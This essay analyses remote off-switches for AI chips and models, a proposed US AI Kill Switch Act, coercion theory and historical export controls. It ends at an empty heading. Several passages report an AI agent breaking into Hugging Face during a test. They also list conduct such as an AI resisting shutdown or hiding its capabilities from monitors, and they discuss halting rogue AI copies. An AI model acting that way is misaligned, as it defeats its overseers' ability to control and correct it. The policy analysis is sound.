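# Off-switches for AI and their use as geopolitical leverage

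## What a remote off-switch is and who wants one

A remote off-switch is any means of disabling a chip, an AI model, an online service or a machine from a distance. Researchers and lawmakers who worry about dangerous AI often ask for one, since the person who needs to stop a system may be on a different continent from the computers that run it. Foreign customers have reason to be wary, because whoever can stop their computers for safety can also stop them for other reasons.

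In a hypothetical case, a company in Jakarta fills a data centre with American AI chips that each need a new permission every month. The permission is a short message that the manufacturer in California signs with a secret key and the chip's own circuits check. The chips run normally as long as the messages arrive, but slow to a crawl or stop if they don't. The American government could therefore shut the data centre down by telling the manufacturer to stop signing, without sending anything to Indonesia. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed twenty ways of controlling AI hardware and classed locks of this sort as technically plausible but still lacking a working prototype.

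The holder of an off-switch is the government, company or other body that can operate it. In the Jakarta case, the manufacturer has the key and Washington can command the manufacturer, so both are holders. Indonesia is a dependent state, meaning a country whose government, firms or army rely on technology that a foreign holder can disable or limit.

### The main terms

Remote disablement means stopping a device or service from a distance, either by sending a command or, as with the Jakarta lock, by withholding something it needs. Disabling an online model takes no special hardware, because the model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and either can close an account or turn the model off. The German broadcaster DW described the "switch" for such a model as a number of technical processes that the company disables or throttles. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*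 (Chavez, 2026) distinguishes the power to cut off service from Washington's power under American law to make American companies hand over data they hold abroad. Foreign buyers often worry about both.

A usage control is a technical or contractual limit on where, by whom or for what a buyer may use an exported product. One example is a clause forbidding the Jakarta company to rent its chips to a foreign army, which might have no technical enforcement. An export control applies earlier. It is a legal rule requiring government permission before a product, technology or service goes to a foreign country or person. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* dates the American system to 1949, when Washington and its NATO allies wanted to keep technology with military uses from the Soviet Union. Since October 2022, the system has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to Chavez, the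 Commerce Department can restrict exports by destination, end use or category of user, including nationality. An export control can therefore cut a foreigner off from a model even if nothing is physically shipped abroad, as happened in June 2026 with two models from the American developer Anthropic.

Location verification checks whether a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. One method relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends the chip a challenge and receives the signed reply 14 milliseconds later, the chip can be no more than 2,100 kilometres away, so it could be in Jakarta but not in Shanghai.

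That signed reply is a simple form of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet engineering reference by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the purpose as letting one end of a connection know whether the other is in the condition it should be in. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has the parts for this. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, which can produce a report for another processor to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats key theft as the main security problem, because a thief could make another chip pass for the original.

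The broadest term is "hardware-enabled mechanism", which means a function built into a chip, its firmware or its server that verifies or enforces a rule about the chip's use. Examples include the monthly lock and a cap on how many chips can exchange data at full speed, which would keep a buyer from assembling a very large cluster. The think tank CNAS (2024) promoted the idea as "on-chip governance mechanisms" and saw export control as a promising early use. Some of these functions only report on the chip, while an off-switch can also stop it.

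### The safety case

The most dramatic reason to want a remote off-switch is that an AI system might act against its operators' intentions. In July 2026 the American developer OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, had already considered how authorities might shut down a rogue system, or one that an attacker was using for a large cyberattack. They think this would be fairly straightforward while the system stays inside data centres, but doubt that anyone could do it once copies have spread to personal computers. The approaches they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

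Advocates want the switch in place early because a shutdown that is easy now may be impossible later. Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, whose governance team asked governments in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) to "preserve the option to halt". By an "Off Switch" the team means the technical, legal and institutional means of closing dangerous AI projects worldwide, without any decision yet to use them. The time needed to build one also supports starting early. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms that meter computing on the chip itself, and four more years before enough of those chips are in use. The MIRI team concedes that an off-switch could serve authoritarian ends, but argues that careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce the risk. That is a weak answer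 for a country that would be subject to a switch someone else controls.

Governments also want to decide who can use powerful AI, but a chip can change hands long after it clears customs. Even identifying the buyer can be hard. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, cites Megaspeed International, whose ultimate owners it says may have ties to China. Press reports describe Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Whoever held a remote switch could disable a chip after the sale if it turned up in the wrong place.

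Enforcement may not need a switch. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists measures that could be running in about a year, including on-site and video inspections, timing-based location checks, and searches of company records for hidden owners. All of them detect violations and leave the response to investigators. Some could also help buyers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that a chip able to prove its location would let an honest owner show that the chip had not gone to a restricted party. Part of the obstacle is that the agency in charge, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, has a small budget and outdated technology.

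If two governments agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, each would want to check that the other was complying. The usual model, nuclear inspection, doesn't transfer well to AI. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and forbidden computations in an AI data centre leave no physical traces to tell them apart. This has led to interest in chips that keep evidence of their own use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would let states make promises that others can verify.

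In that design, the second processor can also enforce rules on the chip, depending on how its firmware is configured. Changing a software setting may therefore be enough to turn a monitor into an off-switch, and a government that agrees to the monitor will want to know who controls that setting. Avellar suggests that export enforcement could be used to test methods for treaty verification. That is sensible engineering, but China would then first encounter the technology as a tool for enforcing American restrictions against it.

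### Four questions to put to any off-switch

The danger an off-switch poses to a dependent state depends on who holds the switch, what may trigger it, how fast it works, and whether the affected party can see, contest or undo its use.

Companies can also hold the switch. Chavez notes that SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without any order from Washington. Some businesses are asking their AI suppliers for contractual powers to stop a system that misbehaves on their premises. That arrangement avoids the political problem because the affected party holds the switch.

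A trigger can be as narrow as a measured breach of an agreed training limit or as broad as an official's judgement. Existing American rules are closer to the broad end. Chavez quotes a provision that lets the government revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

A faster off-switch is better for safety but worse for security of supply. A developer can stop an online model almost at once, which would help in an emergency but could harm a hospital that relies on the model. The Jakarta lock could take up to a month to take effect. That is far too slow to stop a rogue system, but it would give Indonesia some time to negotiate or find another supplier.

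Chavez wants Washington to name the legal authority behind each cut-off, so that the affected party can see and contest it and nobody can present it as a company enforcing its own terms. Whether the affected party can undo the damage depends partly on engineering. The manufacturer in California could sign a new permission the next day, but some proposed chips would blow microscopic fuses if they detected tampering, and no later agreement could restore them.

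### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before the US Congress, offers some concrete answers to these questions. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

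Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would hold the off-switch, though the companies would build and operate the controls. The Act covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, expects few companies to reach the revenue figure. Read literally, the revenue test could also exclude a powerful model in its first months on sale, although the department would update the definitions every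 year.

The department could issue an emergency order once it had determined, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
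- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill excludes events during structured testing, which is odd given its origins. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the dangers behind the June order against Anthropic's models. But the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, and the June order followed a reported way around one model's safeguards, which by itself matches none of the four events.

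An order would have to be proportionate. It could range from suspending particular accounts to shutting the whole system down, and the sponsors also want companies to be able to slow a system without stopping it. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable". Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations of the act and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

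The bill does not distinguish between American and foreign users. If the department stopped a model, a hospital in Lyon would lose it along with a bank in Ohio. Only copies that people had already downloaded to their own machines would still work. The department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the Homeland Security Act, which the bill would amend, defines that term by what is vital to the United States. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission had presented a package of technology laws meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The American bill would require the largest developers, whose models Europeans also use, to maintain a kill switch.

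An order could also be selective. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the department identified as a risk, and they could in principle use the same controls to single out users in one country. The requirement of a prior incident and a proportionate response would limit this, but how much would depend on who could challenge an order. Foreign users would get notice "to the extent practicable", but only the company could appeal. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A foreign ministry that had built a public service on the model would therefore depend on the company's willingness to challenge the order.

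## Why a switch built for safety can be used for pressure

The locked chips in the Jakarta example would stop in the same way whether Washington had found a rogue AI system in the data centre or wanted Indonesia to drop a tariff. Stopping them over the tariff would be coercive use, in which the holder of an off-switch operates it, or threatens to, in order to win a concession unrelated to safety. Economists and political scientists have studied older versions of this problem since the 1960s, and their work helps explain when a dependent state should worry and why a promise from the holder may not reassure it.

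### Hold-up after the purchase

Economists call it "hold-up" when one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside its relationship with another, and the other party uses this to demand better terms. The investor may accept because leaving would lose it even more money. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printer who installs a press for a publisher that has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs the printer $4,000 a day to own and $1,500 to run, so the printer only breaks even. The next-best customer would pay $3,500 a day. Once the press is installed, the publisher can cut its payment to just over $3,500, saving almost $2,000 a day, and the printer will still do better by accepting than by leaving.

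The printer can also hold up the publisher, and this case is closer to an off-switch. A newspaper that can't print tonight loses tonight's edition, so a threat to withdraw the press is powerful. Klein and colleagues point out that the threat is credible even if carrying it out would be illegal, because the damage comes long before a court can rule. They suggest this is one reason newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and choose among printers across the country, generally don't. A hospital that relies on an online AI model is in the newspaper's position, and an appeal under the AI Kill Switch Act would probably come too late to help.

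Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, made such risks central to the theory of the firm. In *Atmosphere, private ordering, and industrial pluralism*, Chassagnon (2021) credits him with using "asset specificity" to explain whether companies make a thing or buy it. Asset specificity is roughly the share of an investment's value that would be lost outside the present relationship. The more specific the asset, the stronger the case for owning it. A country that applied this reasoning to AI would build its own chips and models, which few countries can do.

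A footnote in the 1978 article describes something very like an off-switch. The American ice-cream chain Tastee-Freez made its franchisees buy all the equipment for soft ice cream except the patented feeder, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. Klein and colleagues think the purpose was quality control. A franchisee who let standards slip would lose the feeder, and the rest of the equipment would then have little resale value. But the chain could also threaten to take back the feeders of franchisees who had kept to the rules. Klein and colleagues knew of no chain that had systematically exploited this. They explain that ending one franchise without cause would make it harder to sell others, though that restraint weakens once a chain has finished growing.

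### Hubs that let governments watch and cut off

Hold-up theory usually deals with two parties, whereas many countries depend on the same few makers of AI chips and models. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains that networks of trade, finance and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A government with authority over a hub can then use it against anyone who relies on the network.

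Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments. In the 1970s a large New York bank was developing its own messaging system. Its rivals in Europe and America worried about becoming dependent on it, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative near Brussels. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions were sending more than 6.5 billion messages a year through it. The founders wanted cheaper and safer transfers, but SWIFT became a chokepoint that the United States and its allies later used to trace payments and shut out adversaries.

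Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a government can gain power from a hub it controls. It can learn what others are doing from the information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"), and it can deny them access to the hub (the "chokepoint effect"). Location verification and attestation would give the holder of an AI off-switch some of the power to monitor others, and a licence that expires every month would give it the power to cut them off.

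Besides authority over the hub, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give the orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could collect vast amounts of foreign data from its internet companies but had no comparable way to make them cut other states off. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly fill that gap for AI, since developers would have to keep controls ready for the government to invoke. A law passed for safety reasons can therefore create an institution that coercion needs, but it can't create the hub. Farrell and Newman note that the world oil market has too many sellers for any one government to control it in this way, and the same would apply to AI if buyers had enough suppliers.

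### Why a promise is hard to believe

The holder could promise to use the switch only for safety, but *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows why such promises can fail even between governments that understand each other perfectly. War harms both sides, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it because of a commitment problem, in which one side would have an incentive to break the deal later and no higher authority could stop it. This gives governments reason to distrust each other even when neither is hiding any malice.

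Some concessions can lead to further demands because they strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 Stalin demanded several small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Fearon argues that the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The result was a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Accepting an off-switch is a similar concession because it strengthens whoever holds the switch in every later dispute. Trade can have the same effect. After an 1876 trade agreement, Hawaii's sugar growers came to depend on American buyers, and Washington used the renewal talks to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

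Fearon also observes that a declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. Indonesia could be in that position even if its computing were never cut off, if it gave way on a mining contract whenever someone in Washington mentioned the licences. Fearon adds that the problem arises only if a concession is large enough to shift the balance of power abruptly. A country might therefore accept locked chips in a tenth of its data centres even if it would refuse to have them in every one.

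Indonesia would need an assurance, a credible promise that the holder won't use the switch if Indonesia keeps the agreed rules. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1966 that every coercive threat depends on such a promise. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro quote his example in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021): "One more step and I shoot" works only with the implied promise "And if you stop I won't." The holder of a safety switch also makes a threat, that a data centre which trains a forbidden model will have its chips switched off. If the holder also switches chips off over tariffs, operators who obey the safety rules can lose their chips anyway and have less reason to obey. Using the switch as leverage in other disputes would therefore make it less effective as a safety measure.

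The political scientist Reid Pauly argues that research on coercion has paid too little attention to assurances that a threat will not be carried out, in an article summarised by the Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). *When Do Threats Work?*, Pauly's introduction to a book on the same subject, defines the "assurance dilemma" as the problem that steps that make a threat more believable also make these assurances less believable. The features engineers would want in an off-switch for safety, such as speed and resistance to tampering, therefore also make the holder's promise of restraint harder to trust.

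Pauly explains why a state may expect punishment even if it complies. The state making the threat may use the same punishment to enforce several demands. South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving up their nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue. An off-switch that enforces both safety rules and export policy would create the same problem. Someone else may also be able to punish the state. In the Jakarta case, Congress or the manufacturer could break a president's promise. Compliance may also reveal secrets that prompt new demands, and the same fear makes governments wary of inspectors.

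Even a very strong threat to supply can fail when its target sees no way to end it, as the American oil embargo on Japan shows. In 1941 Japan got about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States, which imposed the embargo to restrain Japanese expansion. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, reports that Japan's negotiators offered concessions in late August and that Roosevelt answered with two more conditions. When they were ready to comply again in November, he added ten more. Leaders in Tokyo concluded that the embargo would stay whatever they did, and chose war. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion fully explains the decision of a fanatical military government.

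An assurance can persuade a state without being perfect. Libya's ruler Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after receiving American and British assurances, and eight years later their air forces helped topple him. Even so, Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015, after the Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. That assurance lasted until May 2018, when a new president left the agreement and restored the sanctions.

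In a survey experiment in March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. They varied which side was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had made further demands. Greater Chinese power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, while a record of restraint made its assurances more credible. The participants were members of the public reading a scenario, and officials deciding whether to buy chips might reason differently. But the result suggests that the United States, as the most powerful holder of off-switches, has the most to gain from a record of not using them.

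### When a state should accept the switch

A simple inequality can put these considerations together. A state accepts the controlled technology if

V + S − qL > W

Here V is the yearly value of the technology and S is the safety benefit that the state would lose by refusing. The state's own officials estimate q, the chance of coercive use in a given year. L is the loss if that happens, whether from a shutdown or from what the state gives up to prevent one. W is the yearly value of the best substitute product or supplier that the holder cannot switch off.

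Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100, S is 5, L is 300 and W is 70. L is three times V because hospitals, banks and ministries have arranged their work around the technology and can't replace it quickly. The state then accepts if q is below (100 + 5 − 70) / 300, or about 11.7 per cent. If a better substitute raises W to 95, the limit falls to about 3.3 per cent.

| Illustrative case | S | L | W | Highest tolerable q |
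|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre substitute | 5 | 300 | 70 | 11.7% |
| Good substitute | 5 | 300 | 95 | 3.3% |
| Hardly any substitute | 5 | 300 | 20 | 28.3% |
| Larger safety benefit | 20 | 300 | 70 | 16.7% |
| Backup that limits the damage | 5 | 100 | 70 | 35.0% |

Quadrupling the safety benefit, S, raises the limit by only five percentage points. S is also likely to be small for most countries, because it covers only the safety that depends on their own participation. If the United States and China both controlled their largest data centres, Indonesia would get most of the safety without accepting a switch itself.

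Backups matter more, because a state that keeps enough uncontrolled computers to run its essential services might cut L to 100, and could then tolerate a 35 per cent chance of coercion. A holder whose real aim was safety might therefore encourage its customers to keep backups too weak to train dangerous models, while one that wanted leverage would discourage them from keeping any.

The model treats q and L as independent, which understates the risk the holder poses. The more a shutdown would hurt, the more the holder can demand, so q probably rises with L. The risk a state assesses when it buys its first chips may have grown by the time it depends on them.

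### When the holder should leave it alone

The holder also has something to lose. Klein and colleagues show that a party tempted to cheat will keep its word if the future business is worth more than the one-off gain. Suppose the holder gains 10 a year from being trusted, and values a gain next year at nine-tenths of the same gain now (a discount factor of 0.9). The coming years are then worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, for a total of 90. If coercion would destroy the trust for good, the holder would be worse off coercing for any gain below 90.

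Coercion can also fail. *When Do Threats Work?* puts the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 per cent, depending on how one counts. Those figures don't cover threats to use off-switches, which may work better or worse. But if a threat had a 30 per cent chance of success and the switch's holder would lose its customer's trust either way, the prize would have to be worth more than three times as much as that trust. Other customers would be watching too, and might start looking for new suppliers.

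All this assumes that whoever decides also bears the loss. With AI chips, a government would usually decide and companies would lose the sales. If 8 of the 10 is company profit and the government counts only the other 2, it values the future at 18. It would then take a coercive gain of 20 even though the country as a whole would lose 90. An administration with two years left in office that also ignored everything after its term would value the future at about 3.4. Fearon mentions a similar explanation for war, that leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He considers it very important in practice, although his article doesn't pursue it. Companies can lobby against a cut-off, and Farrell and Newman list domestic resistance among the things that keep governments from exploiting hubs. But a company can do little once it receives a lawful order.

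The holder's restraint also depends on expecting the relationship to continue. If the customer will leave in three years, when a substitute is ready, the holder has only 24.4 to lose instead of 90. Klein and colleagues point out that a known final date can undo the arrangement. The holder has no reason for restraint in the last year, so the customer leaves a year earlier. That makes the previous year the last one, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. The date is rarely so certain in practice, but a good substitute still makes the customer less tolerant of risk and the holder more willing to use the switch while it works.

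The dependent state can strengthen the holder's restraint by making the relationship more valuable to the holder. If the holder could gain 135 by using the switch for pressure, yearly gains of 15 from the relationship would match it. Klein and colleagues compare payments made for this purpose to insurance premiums. Buyers may prefer a written guarantee of supply, but its value also depends on the holder's reasons to honour it.

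### How the model compares with history

The model implies that an off-switch can deter customers even if nobody ever uses it, because q is a belief. The origin of SWIFT fits this well, since the banks acted on what might happen if they came to depend on a competitor's system. Klein and colleagues likewise expect firms to pay for standby facilities that would make no sense if they could trust their suppliers. A clean record helps reassure buyers, but the holder still has the capability that worries them.

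Threats also change W, which the inequality treats as fixed. According to Farrell and Newman, Beijing appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips when Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its American suppliers in 2018. China was already subsidising its chip industry, so the ban probably sped up an existing policy. Russia reacted similarly after Western politicians merely proposed excluding it from SWIFT over Ukraine in 2014. Vladimir Putin said that countries were setting up alternative payment systems and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on." But a substitute can take many years to build, and a holder may get what it wants before then.

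States without a good substitute may accept considerable risk. In the illustrative case where W is only 20, the state would accept a 28 per cent yearly chance of coercion, so its acceptance would be little evidence that it trusted the holder. European governments objected when the renewed Iran sanctions of 2018 threatened their companies, but most stayed in the American financial system because they gained more from it than they lost. Farrell and Newman still thought that allies could do more than Russia or China to weaken American control, since the Europeans already controlled some important hubs and could plausibly build others.

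## Earlier exports sold with limits on their use

Governments attached limits to powerful exports long before anyone proposed locks for AI chips. Buyers' reactions in four cases give some evidence of how dependent states respond: American supercomputers sold to India, the satellite navigation system GPS, an American encryption chip called Clipper, and Japanese machine tools that lock when somebody moves them. Only the machine tools had an off-switch in the strict sense. The other controls let a government supervise the supercomputers, make GPS less accurate or listen to phone calls encrypted with Clipper.

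### Supercomputers for India

In the mid-1980s, India's government wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, published in December 1986, such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Weaker computers took more than 150 hours, by which time over half of the ten days had passed. But a supercomputer could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union.

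American negotiators wanted Americans to operate the machine and to make surprise inspections. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. After a year of deadlock, Washington reportedly dropped both demands, though the two sides kept their tentative agreement secret. India had also looked at a Japanese supercomputer, but the American and Japanese governments had just agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale, which made buying from Japan less useful as a way to avoid American conditions.

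India then had to settle for a smaller computer than the one it had requested, the two-processor X-MP/24 from the American company Cray Research. Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported in October 1987 that Washington had approved only the single-processor X-MP/14, for $20 million. Until then Cray had sold that model only to America's Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. In a written answer to the upper house of India's parliament, Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), a minister said that the Americans did not consider the larger model "releasable", but that the smaller one met India's needs and used identical processors. But in a private letter to Ronald Reagan that October, which the National Security Archive has published, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements".

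The two sides signed the contract in May 1988, and India's weather centre dedicated the machine in March 1989. Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray* (1996) that it was under direct American security until 1994, and that the US government barred its use for space and nuclear research.

The US Commerce Department's later standard terms, set out in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* by the Bureau of Industry and Security, give an idea of how such conditions worked. The buyer promised not to use the computer for nuclear explosives, missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, or chemical and biological weapons plants. The buyer also needed American permission to move or upgrade it, or to allow any access from outside the site. Security staff monitored the machine around the clock, inspected programs where necessary and denied a password to anyone whose work broke the conditions.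 They kept two years of usage logs, which American officials could examine on short notice along with any program that had run. These controls relied on guards, records and signatures, and gave nobody in Washington a way to stop the computer with a command.

The control took effect in India at least once. Stuart Auerbach described the episode in a 1993 Washington Post article, which a Cray history site reposted as *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021). According to Indian press reports from May 1992, the weather centre's Cray was closed to aeronautical engineers who wanted it for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The United States was helping India to develop the aircraft, and Gandhi's letter had named it as the other symbol of their cooperation in technology. Cray cited the incident as proof that the safeguards worked,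 while the Indian newspapers called it "American highhandedness".

A second sale collapsed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials argued for two years about how to prevent its use in weapons work. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. By then the design was so old that Cray couldn't find another buyer, and it used the machine to test spare parts.

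### The PARAM programme

India had meanwhile built its own supercomputer. According to Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, it decided to do so in 1987, mainly because of delays in getting the Cray and a firm belief that India's scientists could do the job themselves. In August 1988, three months after signing the Cray contract, the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to develop a substitute, with a three-year budget of about $12 million.

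C-DAC couldn't match Cray's very fast processors, so it linked many ordinary ones and divided each calculation among them. A 64-processor prototype was ready in barely two years. The full machine, PARAM 8000, followed in August 1991 with 256 processors, on time and within budget. Its theoretical peak met the target of a billion arithmetic operations a second, but it sustained 100 to 200 million in real applications.

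The two sides of the American debate drew opposite lessons from PARAM. Cray's director of trade affairs told Auerbach that Washington had "essentially created competition" for American companies. PARAM cost $350,000, while a basic Cray cost $10 million, and it had found customers in Canada, Britain, Germany and Russia. The latest PARAM was nominally 28 times as powerful as the machine India had tried to buy. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a think tank, thought PARAM vindicated the policy, and argued that someone's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell him an assault rifle.

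Later evidence supports Milhollin's view of the substitute's quality. Martin and Raghuram counted 30 PARAM sales by 1996, only four of them abroad. Buyers had to adapt their own programs to the machine. A former C-DAC engineer who had helped move the weather centre's software to it said that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. By then he worked for Cray's new owner, and C-DAC's director disputed his account. But India's main nuclear research centre, which had also built its own supercomputer, was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed work. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by the US Congress's auditors, judged that computers from India, China and Russia probably had limited capabilities, and that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market.

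India never became independent of foreign suppliers either. C-DAC developed everything in PARAM except the chips. When the first chips proved too weak, it switched to processors from Intel, an American company. TOP500's *India Installs Multi Petaflop Supercomputers at Two Weather and Climate Centers* reports that the weather centre later bought another Cray, capable of 2.8 million billion operations a second.

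PARAM improved India's position as a customer. Cray returned to the Indian market in the mid-1990s with much more advanced models after Washington relaxed its rules. C-DAC's director suspected that the Americans wanted to keep an Indian industry from developing. The general advance of computing could explain the relaxation just as well, since Washington was easing its controls for many countries at the time. A former C-DAC scientist feared that India would neglect its own machines once it had Crays and then be refused the best models again. If he was right, a country has to maintain a substitute even when nobody needs it, which is expensive in a field that moves this fast.

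### The deliberate error in GPS

The US Defense Department, which built GPS, deliberately added timing errors to the public signal so that civilians could navigate but an enemy could not use it to guide weapons precisely. A GPS receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. Because the signals travel at the speed of light, an error of a third of a millionth of a second in a satellite's clock makes the receiver misjudge the distance by 100 metres. The department called the feature Selective Availability and gave its own forces and some allies equipment that could remove the error.

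From 1990, the error almost continuously affected all civilian users worldwide, including Americans. The main exception was during the Gulf War of 1990–91, when the Pentagon turned the feature off because it had too few military receivers and many American soldiers were carrying civilian ones.

President Clinton ended Selective Availability at midnight on 1 May 2000. Until then, civilian GPS users could expect a position accurate to within 100 metres. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* put the new figure at 20 metres, which cuts the area a rescue team must search by a factor of 25. Many receivers were more accurate still, and Clinton described the gain as tenfold.

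Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, gave commercial and military reasons for the decision. The government wanted the world to use American navigation technology, and had promised in 1996 to end the degradation within ten years. Threat assessments had concluded that ending it early would hardly affect national security. The armed forces had also shown that they could deny GPS in a chosen region, so they no longer needed to degrade it everywhere.

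None of this had kept buyers away. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) counted more than four million users before the change and expected an $8 billion market to double within three years. It credited the system's dominance to the policy of giving everyone the signal and the receiver specifications for free. An error of 100 metres hardly matters to a ship in mid-ocean, and people who needed more precision could often use a supplementary service, such as the US Coast Guard's, which was accurate to between one and three metres. Without GPS, most countries would have had no satellite navigation.

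The US government went on reassuring users for years. After the attacks of September 2001 it announced that it had not turned the error back on and did not intend to, though it added that GPS remained "responsive to the National Command Authorities", meaning the president and the defence secretary. In September 2007, according to the government's own history, *Selective Availability*, it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, to remove a source of uncertainty for civilian users. Leaving the hardware out is a much stronger assurance than a statement of policy, because a later president can't reverse it with an order. But it covered only the worldwide error. The United States could still deny GPS in one region, which is the power a dependent state has most reason to fear.

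### The rival satellite systems

Distrust of GPS was only part of the reason several large powers built their own satellite navigation systems. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of its system, GLONASS, in 1982, eight years before Selective Availability began. GLONASS was a cold-war military programme that the Soviet Union would have wanted however the United States ran GPS.

The European Union's Galileo comes closer to being a response to foreign control. In 1999 the European Commission argued that Europe should not depend on a system that a foreign military ran and could degrade or withdraw. The Pentagon objected to Galileo in late 2001, mainly because the planned signals might interfere with its own. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without such projects Europeans would become vassals. European ministers released the main development money in March 2002, almost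 two years after Clinton had ended the deliberate error. The ministers also wanted work for Europe's space industry and a civilian service with guarantees for aviation. Galileo began offering services in December 2016.

China began its BeiDou programme in 1994, two years before the crisis that Chinese accounts often give as its origin. In 1996, missiles that China fired into the sea near Taiwan supposedly went astray because the United States had cut off GPS. The American government has never confirmed the cutoff, but the crisis may have made the programme more urgent. BeiDou achieved worldwide coverage in 2020.

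The rival systems also helped countries that could never have built their own. An ordinary phone now receives signals from GPS, GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou, so a user in Jakarta would probably not notice if one of them failed. A substitute built by one large state can therefore reduce a foreign owner's leverage over many smaller states, at no cost to those states.

### The Kargil story

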